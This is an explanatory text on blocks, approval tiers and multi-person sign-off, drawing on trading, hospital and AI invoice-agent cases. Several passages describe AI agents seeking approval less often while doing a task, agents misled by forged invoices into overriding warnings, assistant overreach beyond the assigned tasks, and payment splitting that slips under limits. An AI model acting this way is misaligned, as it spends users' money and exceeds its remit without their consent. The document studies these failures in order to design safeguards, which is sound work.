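The $2 billion limit on each stock was a poor substitute, because the basket spread the error across hundreds of stocks. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each. The firm later reduced the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below that level could still add up to $87 billion. Similarly, an invoice agent whose payment credential has a limit of €50,000 per payment but no daily limit can still send 40 payments of €49,000.

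Because PTE checked each stock separately, it cancelled only the 58 orders that broke a hard limit and let the rest of the basket continue. That many breaches in one basket probably meant the whole basket was a mistake. PTE could have held the entire basket instead, but this approach would also have delayed some genuine baskets in which one order was too large.

Even a limit on total value can let serious errors through. New York's $4 billion limit was almost 70 times the value of the London trader's intended trade. If the trader had multiplied the order by 50 instead of by more than 7,000, the basket would have been worth $2.9 billion and stayed under the limit. Reducing the limit to $100 million would catch this error but would also block large trades that clients want.

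A second kind of limit, which compares an order's size with the stock's trading volume, can cover part of this gap. PTE had a hard block on orders exceeding 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders that used the algorithms faced a soft block at 30%. The FCA found that extending the hard block to orders that used the algorithms would have stopped every order in the basket.

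### Who can change a limit

A hard block offers little more protection than a soft one if the people it restrains can raise its limit and resubmit a request. In a different Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum permitted value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. Each change required a committee's approval, but the traders did not know this.

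Technical staff can also remove a hard block by accident. In January 2021, one of Citigroup's trading desks asked for some duplicate checks to be switched off in the software that sends orders to exchanges. A bug also disabled the control that stopped repeated orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the software generated more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's monitoring teams, who had received no alerts because the alerts came from the disabled control.

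Soft blocks need a different kind of attention, since a firm can learn from how often people override them. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE and another system were appropriate. A review might have shown which warnings traders routinely dismissed. Three months after the auditors' report, a trader on the desk that would place the 2022 order closed a pop-up that turned out to signal a real fault. The trader explained that the same pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. Such repetition leads to habituation, which the firm could have reduced by fixing the data.

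### A hard block that delayed treatment

A trading system can refuse a $444 billion order without harming anyone, because no client wants one. Hospitals have more difficulty deciding which drug combinations to block, because a combination that is dangerous for most patients may be necessary for a few.

Prescribing software displays a warning when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% for drug interactions and attributes them partly to poor design and warnings with little clinical relevance. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that leads doctors to miss the warnings that matter.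 But a high override rate can also reflect good judgment, since a doctor who receives nine false alarms in every ten warnings should override those nine.

A hospital can respond by making its most important warnings harder to override. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began at two hospitals in August 2006. Strom and Schinnar published the trial with their colleagues in 2010 and describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

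The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospital's pharmacists already telephoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing the combination. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to either this existing practice or a new alert.

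The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Strom and Schinnar call it a "nearly hard-stop" alert because a doctor could get around it by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Doctors used the on-screen exception only seven times.

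The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the new group, 111 of 194 alerts (57%) were successful. In the comparison group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder after 20 of them (13.5%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the new alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but a difference remained at the end.

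The trial would count an alert as successful even if the doctor gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. The researchers therefore looked separately for delayed treatment, and found four cases among the 52 patients in the new group whose prescriptions had triggered alerts. One patient received the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, should have received it as a preventive treatment but did not. The other two went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three.

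The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases. The board had originally been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. They also did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented, so the trial does not show whether patients were better or worse off overall. It does show that a hard block can change what doctors prescribe and still keep some patients from drugs they need. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom later said that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a justified one was blocking a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

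### What later studies add

The evidence that alerts change prescribing is better than the evidence that they help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and the randomised trials found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). The warfarin trial is among the eight because prescribing did change.

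Only seven of the studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed reported better patient outcomes, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. Most did not measure patient outcomes. One found more surgical infections after the alerts began, although the paper described the rate as acceptable.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared warnings of different strength within one system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024. The software either reminded the doctor of a problem, asked the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason, or required a revision.

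| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign these levels at random. It used reminders for many prescriptions where the drug did not seem to match the diagnosis, and warnings for most problems with dose or quantity. Doctors may have found the dosing warnings more convincing, so the strength of the alert probably explains only part of the difference. Tang and colleagues also had no independent judgement of which flagged prescriptions were wrong and did not track what happened to patients.

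A rule at the same hospital missed almost every case of one dosing error. The prescribing system defaulted to two sprays of a steroid nasal spray in each nostril, double the recommended dose for children aged 3 to 11. The review software read the "2" as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, so it flagged only two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose. Pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule in April 2024, and in May it flagged 3,022. Making the old rule mandatory would have achieved almost nothing, because the software was misreading the dose. Citigroup's trader had made a similar mistake by entering a dollar amount as a number of index units.

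### When to warn and when to block

The benefit of replacing a soft block with a hard one depends on what people do after a warning. Suppose that p is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. People override the warning for a share a of the harmful requests and a share b of the sound ones. If each harmful request that goes through costs L, and each sound request that the system refuses costs D, the hard block is worth having when:

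p × a × L > (1 − p) × b × D

The left side is the harm a hard block would prevent, and the right side is the loss from stopping sound requests that a warning would have let through.

Suppose a company's software flags 100 payments to suppliers with new account numbers, and four are frauds. Staff override the warning for three of the frauds and for 90 of the 96 legitimate payments. If each fraud costs €18,400, a hard block would save €55,200 by stopping those three. It would also stop the 90 legitimate payments. If each of those refusals costs €200 in staff time and late fees, the total is €18,000 and the block is worthwhile. If suppliers stop deliveries and each refusal costs €1,000, the total is €90,000 and the company would do better with the warning.

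A hard block on baskets above $4 billion at Citigroup's London desk would have stopped almost no sound requests, and the potential loss was enormous and hard to reverse once the shares had been sold. A hard block suits cases like this, where a number that the software can measure separates mistakes from genuine requests. It also suits prescriptions of isotretinoin in pregnancy, provided that the hospital's records are accurate.

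In the warfarin trial, the software could detect that a patient was due to receive two drugs, but it could not distinguish a harmful combination from a necessary one. That depended on how urgently the patient needed the antibiotic, which the doctor was better placed to judge. A soft block makes more sense when the person placing the request has important information that the software lacks, and when a wrong decision does limited or reversible damage. It also has to appear rarely enough that people read it. Rarity helps hard blocks too. One study in a review summarised by TechTarget suggested that clinicians had accepted hard-stop alerts because they seldom appeared.

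Some requests can do harm whether they are allowed or refused. A hospital or bank can block these unless someone other than the requester approves them, which makes approval an enforced precondition. After an earlier error in 2018, Citigroup promised that traders would need a senior desk head's approval to place orders with no price limit. A second person might have questioned a $196 billion basket, but several people approved Citigroup's payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020 without catching the mistake.

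This arrangement does more harm when the approver responds slowly. Doctors in the warfarin trial could telephone a pharmacist, yet four patients had their treatment delayed or omitted. A safer design might send each refused order to a pharmacist on duty, so treatment would not depend on a busy doctor making a call.

The Shanghai hospital avoided long delays but made pharmacist review too easy to bypass. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, the software sent it to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. Of the 1,384 cases sent for review, 295 timed out, so the software issued or could have issued those prescriptions without a pharmacist's answer. Doctors could also overrule a pharmacist who objected. They rejected 60 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. The pharmacist's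 review was therefore advisory, even though the prescription appeared to be waiting for a decision.

When an AI agent makes the request, a soft block may still help it correct a mistyped amount. But if the agent has accepted a forged invoice as genuine, it may cite that invoice as its reason for overriding the warning. A company that wants a person to decide has to prevent the agent from using this override, as with the emergency override.

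## Deciding which actions need approval

If an invoice agent needed approval for every step, requests to approve payments would be hard to spot among those for database lookups. The company using it therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval, usually before it has seen any requests.

### Amount, reversibility, people affected and novelty

The amount of money is the easiest criterion to apply, because the software only has to compare it with a limit. A company might let its agent pay invoices below £1,000 and require approval for larger ones, perhaps with more approvers as the sum rises. But an action can do serious harm without costing anything. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists mistakes made in testing by Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. In one case, it set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

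*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Moving a file to the bin and deleting it permanently both remove it from a folder, but the user can restore only the binned file, and many systems empty the bin after 30 days.

Mistakes that reach other people are usually harder to put right. An agent can correct an entry in its user's private calendar without telling anyone. If it emails a customer the wrong price, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first email. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats sending communications as irreversible in its guidance on which actions need approval.

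An unusual request deserves more suspicion even if the sum is small. IMDA's example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. But the software has to compare the right detail, such as the account number in the forged invoice, which was the only thing that was new.

IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, since one person may want to approve purchases that another would leave to the agent. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a person cannot approve each action if the system has to act faster than a competent person can review it.

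### Sorting actions into tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Tier | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Look up a purchase order | The agent does it |
| Notify | Move a paid invoice to the archive | The agent does it and tells the manager |
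| Approve | Pay an invoice or change a supplier's account number | The agent waits for the manager |

AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that the agent's requests must pass through. Only the "approve" tier makes human approval an enforced precondition, while a notification provides advisory review.

A second page of guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It lets agents read data without approval but recommends approval even for low-risk changes, with tougher requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Archiving an invoice would need a person's approval under AWS's guidance but only a notification under the first page. Letting agents read data freely is also risky, because an agent that opens payroll records could quote them in its next email.

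IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, an agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

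Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the requests that no engineer saw. Dayos considers this sufficient because every action in that tier is reversible. This seems optimistic for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back will not recover whatever the impostor has copied.

### Operator's confirmations

OpenAI built an early version of such a scheme into Operator, released as a research preview in January 2025. Operator asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email, and refused banking transactions and share trading. On some sensitive websites, including email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, users also had to take over to enter passwords and payment details.

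Before adding these controls, OpenAI gave the agent 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes. Users could have undone eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe, including the medication reminder and an email to the wrong person. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but a confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake.

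The confirmations also depended on the model, which OpenAI had trained to ask for them, rather than on a separate enforcement point. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI reported that a later version reached 94% and asked every time for the test's financial transactions. In July 2025, OpenAI gave Operator's abilities to a new product, ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent's expanded controls.

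### Who decides which tier applies

A model that decides for itself when to ask may ask less often once it has a task to finish. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on scenarios involving files, messages and purchases. In one test, each model saw a proposed action and chose whether to go ahead, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. In another, the models worked through some of the same scenarios using simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often in the second test. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

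The cause is unclear because the tests differed in several ways. For example, the second test didn't mention permission or show the model a proposed action. Still, a company that asks a model whether it would seek approval for a payment may get an answer that is more cautious than the model's actual behaviour.

Some criteria also affected the models' decisions more than others. The models went ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model, when an action was irreversible, but at most 17 points less often when its result was visible to other people. These figures are rough because some of the paired scenarios differed in more than the feature being tested.

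Written rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies in simple test cases, they scored at least 97%, and their six errors were all unnecessary questions. A company should write down its criteria even if it also uses an enforcement point, because an agent given the rules will submit fewer requests that the software has to refuse.

AWS advises against letting a language model assign the tier if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A forged invoice, for example, could describe the payment as routine and low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules based on details such as the type of action, the time of day and how often similar requests arrive. A model can also suggest a tier, but the fixed rules should determine it.

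Fixed rules can still fail if the software mislabels a tool. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to label 120 tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting data, and then simulated rules that banned each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The set was designed to include ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower in ordinary use.

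Some actions will not fit any rule. When an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, IMDA recommends refusing it by default.

### When review is worth its cost

A company still has to decide how large a payment must be before a person reviews it. Suppose that p is the chance that a request is harmful and L is the loss if it goes through. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. Review prevents a share of that loss equal to the detection rate, d. It also costs c per request in staff time and delay. If the approver wrongly refuses a share f of sound requests, and each refusal loses a benefit B, review is worthwhile when:

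p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, each review costs £15, and the manager wrongly refuses 1% of sound invoices at a cost of £500 each. Wrong refusals add about £5 to the average cost of a review, bringing it to about £20. If the manager detects 60% of frauds, review is worthwhile when the potential loss exceeds about £33,000. If the manager detects only 15%, the threshold rises to about £133,000.

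The forged €18,400 invoice falls well below either figure. But fraud is much more common among some invoices than others. In the earlier example of payments to new account numbers, four in 100 were fraudulent. With the other costs unchanged, the thresholds would be:

| Invoices | Chance of fraud | Threshold if d = 60% | Threshold if d = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | £33,000 | £133,000 |
| New account number | 4% | £825 | £3,300 |

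A company with these costs should review most payments to new accounts, even if the manager is not very good at spotting fraud. Fewer payments need review when some of the money can be recovered. If the bank usually recovers half of a fraudulent payment, a payment has to be twice as large to justify a review.

The chance of harm also depends on the agent. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that can attempt a repair or question a person first. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting has an expected loss of 7.0 and asking has one of 5.4, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should attempt the repair. A company that changes its agent should therefore recalculate its thresholds, because the new agent may make more or fewer mistakes.

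*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a simpler rule, which assumes that review catches every error. A company should review an action if its expected harm without review, h, exceeds the cost of review, c. The rule changes if errors spread through later actions that nobody checks. An invoice agent might, for example, save a wrong account number and use it for the next ten payments. If a is the share of actions that run without review and β measures how quickly errors spread, the average cost per action is:

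(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

When h is less than c, the cheapest choice is a = (c − h) / (2βh), or no review at all if this value exceeds 1. In the source's example, the harm is a third of the cost of review and the best value of a is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions. If a review costs £15, this saves only about 30p per action compared with reviewing nothing.

These calculations use averages, which can be misleading if one loss could ruin the company. A company with £200,000 in the bank might sensibly review every payment above £20,000, because a single large fraud could leave it unable to pay its staff.

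### Splitting a payment to stay below the limit

A fraudster who learns that a company reviews payments above £33,000 can send three invoices for £12,000 each. The agent will pay all three without review, although the total is £36,000.

Spending can be split into amounts too small to need approval even when no one intends fraud. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies. It needs approval for any purchase above $100 and must not spend more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, which each pass the single-purchase check but total $270. If the software keeps no running total, it cannot detect the breach.

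Limits have to cover running totals as well as single payments. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A rolling daily total covers the previous 24 hours, so an agent cannot spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

The total must also include payments that the system has accepted but not yet sent. Suppose an agent has spent £20,000 of a £30,000 limit and submits two payments of £8,000 at the same time. If the software checks each against the remaining £10,000, both pass and the total reaches £36,000. *AESP* prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the money before processing another request.

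Conflicting limits can create another gap. AESP allows a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. This makes it easy to give an agent a separate allowance for each supplier, but a generous emergency policy could let through a payment that the everyday policy would block. Yan's software applies the strictest matching rule instead.

Running totals work only if the software can group related payments. A fraudster who poses as three suppliers will have three separate totals. Adding up payments by bank account would expose the fraud if all three suppliers shared an account. If they used different accounts, only a limit on the agent's total spending would help.

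When a payment would take the total over its limit, the software can hold it for approval. The approver should see the earlier payments too, because the one that crosses the limit may be for a few hundred pounds and look ordinary.

### When each step looks harmless

Some harmful sequences of actions have no running total that software can track. Suppose an agent asks to give an outside consultant access to a shared folder, and a manager approves because the consultant needs some documents. The next day, the agent asks to save the customer list in the same folder, and a colleague approves it as a routine backup. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they give the consultant the customer list.

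Kurady and colleagues show how a sequence of actions can also bypass a rule requiring human approval. In one example, an insurer requires a manager's approval before it offers cover to a customer with more than $250,000 of past losses. The software finds $210,000 and sends the case for an automatic quote. A later document adds $75,000, but the software does not repeat the check, so the customer receives a quote without a manager's approval.

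In another example, the insurer requires a senior decision if an application has three or more problems. The software initially finds four. One component matches two addresses to the same property, another marks a loss as a duplicate, and a third discards a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one problem is left when the software counts them. Together, the three components have removed the requirement for a senior decision, although none of them had the authority to determine who should review the application.

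An approval can fail in a similar way if the approver sees only a summary. Kurady and colleagues describe a file that gets slightly shorter at each of several stages. The original contains five reasons for caution, but the underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover, sees only one and approves. More careful reading would not have helped, because the other four were no longer in the file.

The remedy depends on where the information changes or disappears. The insurer can recheck total losses just before issuing the quote, count problems from the original documents and give the underwriter access to the full application. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that rereading everything may take almost as much work as making the decision without automation. Their cases are illustrations and do not show how often such failures happen.

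Asking a person to approve the whole plan can make it easier to see how the steps connect. The approval then has to bind every step, and the request has to show the plan and how its steps combine.

### An experiment with standing rules

Users can set standing rules for which actions need approval. Yan tested whether this protected people more than approving every action or having a model choose which ones to show them.

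The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks, and Yan calls them "overreach".

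One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group decided only on the ten that a language model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

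| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than in the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

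Participants rarely used their rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions came back to them for approval. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they had to decide on, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action and 46% in the automated-review group. This comparison is not entirely fair, because "never" rules had already removed some actions that cautious participants might have refused. But the standing-rules group still had the lowest overall blocking rate, which includes those automatic refusals. Yan could not establish why. Setting rules may have made participants feel they had already been careful,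 but the experiment did not test this.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything necessary. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they did not know which requests were coming. Participants also sometimes changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand should never happen but that later came to them for approval.

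Overreach was not always harmful. All 31 participants with standing rules who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and few would have regretted it. But even without that request, participants with standing rules approved 61% of requests, compared with 32% in the group that had to review every action.

The study has other weaknesses. The day was fictional, and nobody could lose real money. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had finished, but the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 participants who were originally randomized. The results provide little evidence of how well a model can block overreach without human help, because the model referred every case to a person.

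Standing rules reduced the number of approval requests, but the saving in total time was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company could not have learned from their impressions which design protected them best.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests they will receive if they choose "ask". Software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. AWS recommends limiting each permission to a specific command or resource, and either excluding riskier actions or asking people to reconfirm them periodically. An invoice agent might be allowed to pay £200 a month to the electricity supplier's existing account, but still need approval for a larger payment or a change of account.

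## Approval by several people in high-value transactions

A finance manager who approves a £200,000 payment alone may be dishonest or miss a forged account number. Many organisations therefore require more than one person to approve a large payment or a drastic technical change. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "dual authorization" in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AC-3(2), a system carries out certain commands only after two authorised people approve them. NIST says this reduces the risk from insiders who misuse their access, but a second approver can also catch an honest mistake.

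### Sequences, thresholds, roles and vetoes

In maker-checker approval, two people act in sequence. The *Delegation of Signing Authority* (2024), from the government of the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, requires one official to prepare the document for each transaction and another to authorise it. If an invoice agent prepares the documents instead, only one person looks at each payment, so a company that still wants two people to look needs a second checker.

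In m-of-n approval, the system asks n people at once and acts when any m of them agree. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this for a fixed list of sensitive operations. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the operation stays pending until enough approvers agree. If too few agree within 24 hours, the request expires, and silence counts as rejection. An approved operation runs automatically with the requester's own permissions, so approvers cannot grant access the requester lacks. AWS's *Create an approval team* sets a minimum of three approvers and two approvals, and recommends requiring approval from fewer than all the approvers.

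Asking approvers at the same time is usually faster than asking them in sequence. Suppose three managers would take one, three and nine hours to answer. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if all three are asked at once, the payment can go out after three hours. Asking the two fastest in sequence would take four hours, and asking the slowest and one other in sequence would take at least ten.

A rule can also require approval from particular roles. For a new account number, the invoice system might require one approval from finance and one from security. The finance manager can confirm that the company owes the money, and the security specialist can check whether the supplier's email account has been hacked, which two finance managers might both miss.

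Under a 2-of-3 rule, a payment goes out when two managers approve it, even if the third has called the supplier and discovered fraud. A veto prevents this by letting one refusal stop the payment, but it also lets one overcautious or absent-minded manager block payments to honest suppliers. A company could instead have a refusal pause the payment until the other approvers have read the reason and voted again.

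The enforcement point can apply these rules with a few extra checks just before it pays:

```
votes  = approvals of r that match fingerprint(r.payment)
people = the different people who cast those votes
remove the requester, and anyone no longer on the approver list
if people has fewer than m members: stop
if people lacks a required role: stop
if someone with a veto has refused: stop
```

Binding applies to each vote separately, so a change to the account number after the first approval voids that vote.

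### Bands for larger sums

Many organisations divide payments into bands and require more approvers, or more senior ones, as the sum rises. Fareham Borough Council's *Authorisation Limits* (2016), from southern England, sets personal limits for ordinary spending of £10,000 for nominated staff, £75,000 for heads of service and £1.5 million for directors. A finance officer other than the first approver must also approve any payment above £50,000, and the chief finance officer must approve any above £1 million.

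Bristol City Council requires a committee to approve some spending above £1 million. The payment then cannot be made until the chief finance officer authorises it, and no one else can do so.

A transaction may need more senior approval because of its nature as well as its size. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, lets departments spend up to set limits without its approval, but they must seek approval for "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending of any amount. Repercussive spending is spending likely to create costs elsewhere in government. Each department has to recognise which proposals fall into this category. If it misses one, the auditors can tell it to seek the Treasury's approval afterwards, which may be too late to stop the spending.

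The earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost can also suggest where to set the bands. If each approver detects 60% of frauds, as the better manager did in that example, a second approver can catch only the 40% that the first one missed, but costs almost as much. A payment therefore has to be about 2.5 times as large (1 divided by 0.4) to justify the second review. The same applies to a third approver, provided that each judges independently:

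| Approver | Worthwhile above, new account number (4% fraudulent) | Worthwhile above, all invoices (0.1% fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|
| First | £825 | £33,000 |
| Second | £2,000 | £82,000 |
| Third | £4,900 | £204,000 |

A company with these costs might give its invoice agent the following bands:

| Payment | Supplier's usual account | New or changed account |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2,000 | No approval | One finance manager |
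| £2,000 to £30,000 | No approval | One finance manager and one person from security |
| £30,000 to £80,000 | One finance manager | Any two of three finance managers, and one person from security |
| Above £80,000 | Any two of three finance managers | As above, plus the finance director and a 24-hour wait |

The forged €18,400 invoice would need approval from finance and security because its account number had changed. A company that could not survive losing £30,000 should set lower limits.

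Like other limits, the bands need running totals to catch split payments. Lift Schools, an English school trust, forbids staff to get round its limits by splitting invoices or contracts, even unintentionally. This policy and Fareham's rule requiring a second signature on cheques above £50,000 both depend on employees following them, and the cheque rule works only if someone notices a missing signature. Fareham's electronic expenses system, by contrast, controls who can authorise each claim.

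### The arithmetic of m-of-n approval

Suppose that n approvers all consider a harmful request and that each wrongly approves it with probability q. The system acts if at least m of them approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful execution is:

P = Σ C(n,k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n

Here k is the number of people who wrongly approve, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For a 2-of-3 rule with q = 5%, the chance that one particular pair approves while the third person refuses is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.24%. Three pairs are possible, so the chance that exactly two people approve is 0.71%. Adding the 0.01% chance that all three approve brings the total to 0.73%.

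The same sum gives the chance of reaching enough people if q is replaced with a, the probability that each approver is available before the deadline. The table uses a = 90% and two values of q. The higher value, 40%, matches the manager who detects 60% of frauds.

| Rule | Wrongful execution, q = 5% | Wrongful execution, q = 40% | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 40% | 90% |
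| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 16% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 35% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 32% | 99.1% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 66% | 99.95% |

If approvers are careful, requiring approval from two of three people (2-of-3) is safer than relying on a single approver, and enough approvers are more likely to be available. A 2-of-2 rule is safer still, but either person's absence stops the payment. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 improves both safety and availability but interrupts two more people.

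These advantages depend heavily on q. When each approver misses 40% of frauds, a 2-of-3 rule reduces wrongful executions only from 40% to 35%. When each misses 85%, as the less attentive manager in the earlier cost example did, the rule raises wrongful executions from 85% to 94%. A 2-of-3 rule outperforms one approver only if each person catches more than half of the harmful requests. Under this formula, requiring every approver to agree always helps, but it helps little when approvers rarely refuse anything. For example, 72% of frauds still get through two approvers who each miss 85%.

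Availability also falls when approvers wrongly refuse sound requests. If each available approver refuses 1% of them, the chance that a sound payment gets approved under the 2-of-3 rule drops from 97.2% to 96.7%.

The formula describes honest mistakes. A dishonest approver will always approve their own fraud, so the fraud succeeds if enough colleagues fail to notice it. With q = 5% for the others, the chance of success is 9.8% under 2-of-3 and 1.4% under 3-of-5, whereas a dishonest sole approver could always send the money. All these figures are too optimistic if the approvers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same misleading summary.

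### Why a longer list of approvers weakens the rule

A company that finds it hard to reach two approvers may add more people to the list. This makes approval easier to get for every payment, including a fraudulent one. Under a 2-of-3 rule, three different pairs of people could wrongly approve a payment; under 2-of-5, ten could. If each approver independently has a 5% chance (q) of wrongly approving a payment, the chance of a wrongful execution roughly triples, from 0.73% to 2.3%. With eight eligible approvers it reaches 5.7%, which is higher than the 5% risk with a single approver.

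This assumes that everyone considers the request and that refusals do not count against it. The increase may be smaller if the software stops asking once two people have answered. But it can be larger if the requester chooses whom to ask, because an agent or employee who wants a payment to go through could send it to the two most lenient managers.

Raising m along with n avoids the problem, as the 3-of-5 figures show. A company can also keep a long list but have the software choose three people at random for each payment. The chance of a wrongful execution is then the 2-of-3 figure, however long the list. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder. Random selection also does this, because a dishonest manager cannot know in advance whom to recruit.

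Required roles can also reduce the chance of a wrongful execution. Suppose two people in finance and two in security can approve a payment. Under a 2-of-4 rule, there are six possible pairs and the chance of a wrongful execution is 1.4%. If the rule requires one person from each department, only four pairs qualify and the chance falls to 0.95%. The chance of reaching enough people also falls, from 99.6% to 98.0%.

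### Counting approvals in workflow software

The easiest way to enforce an m-of-n rule is to store the approvals in a database and have software count them. This stops the agent and ordinary staff from bypassing the rule, but an administrator may be able to change the threshold, edit the database or sign in as someone else.

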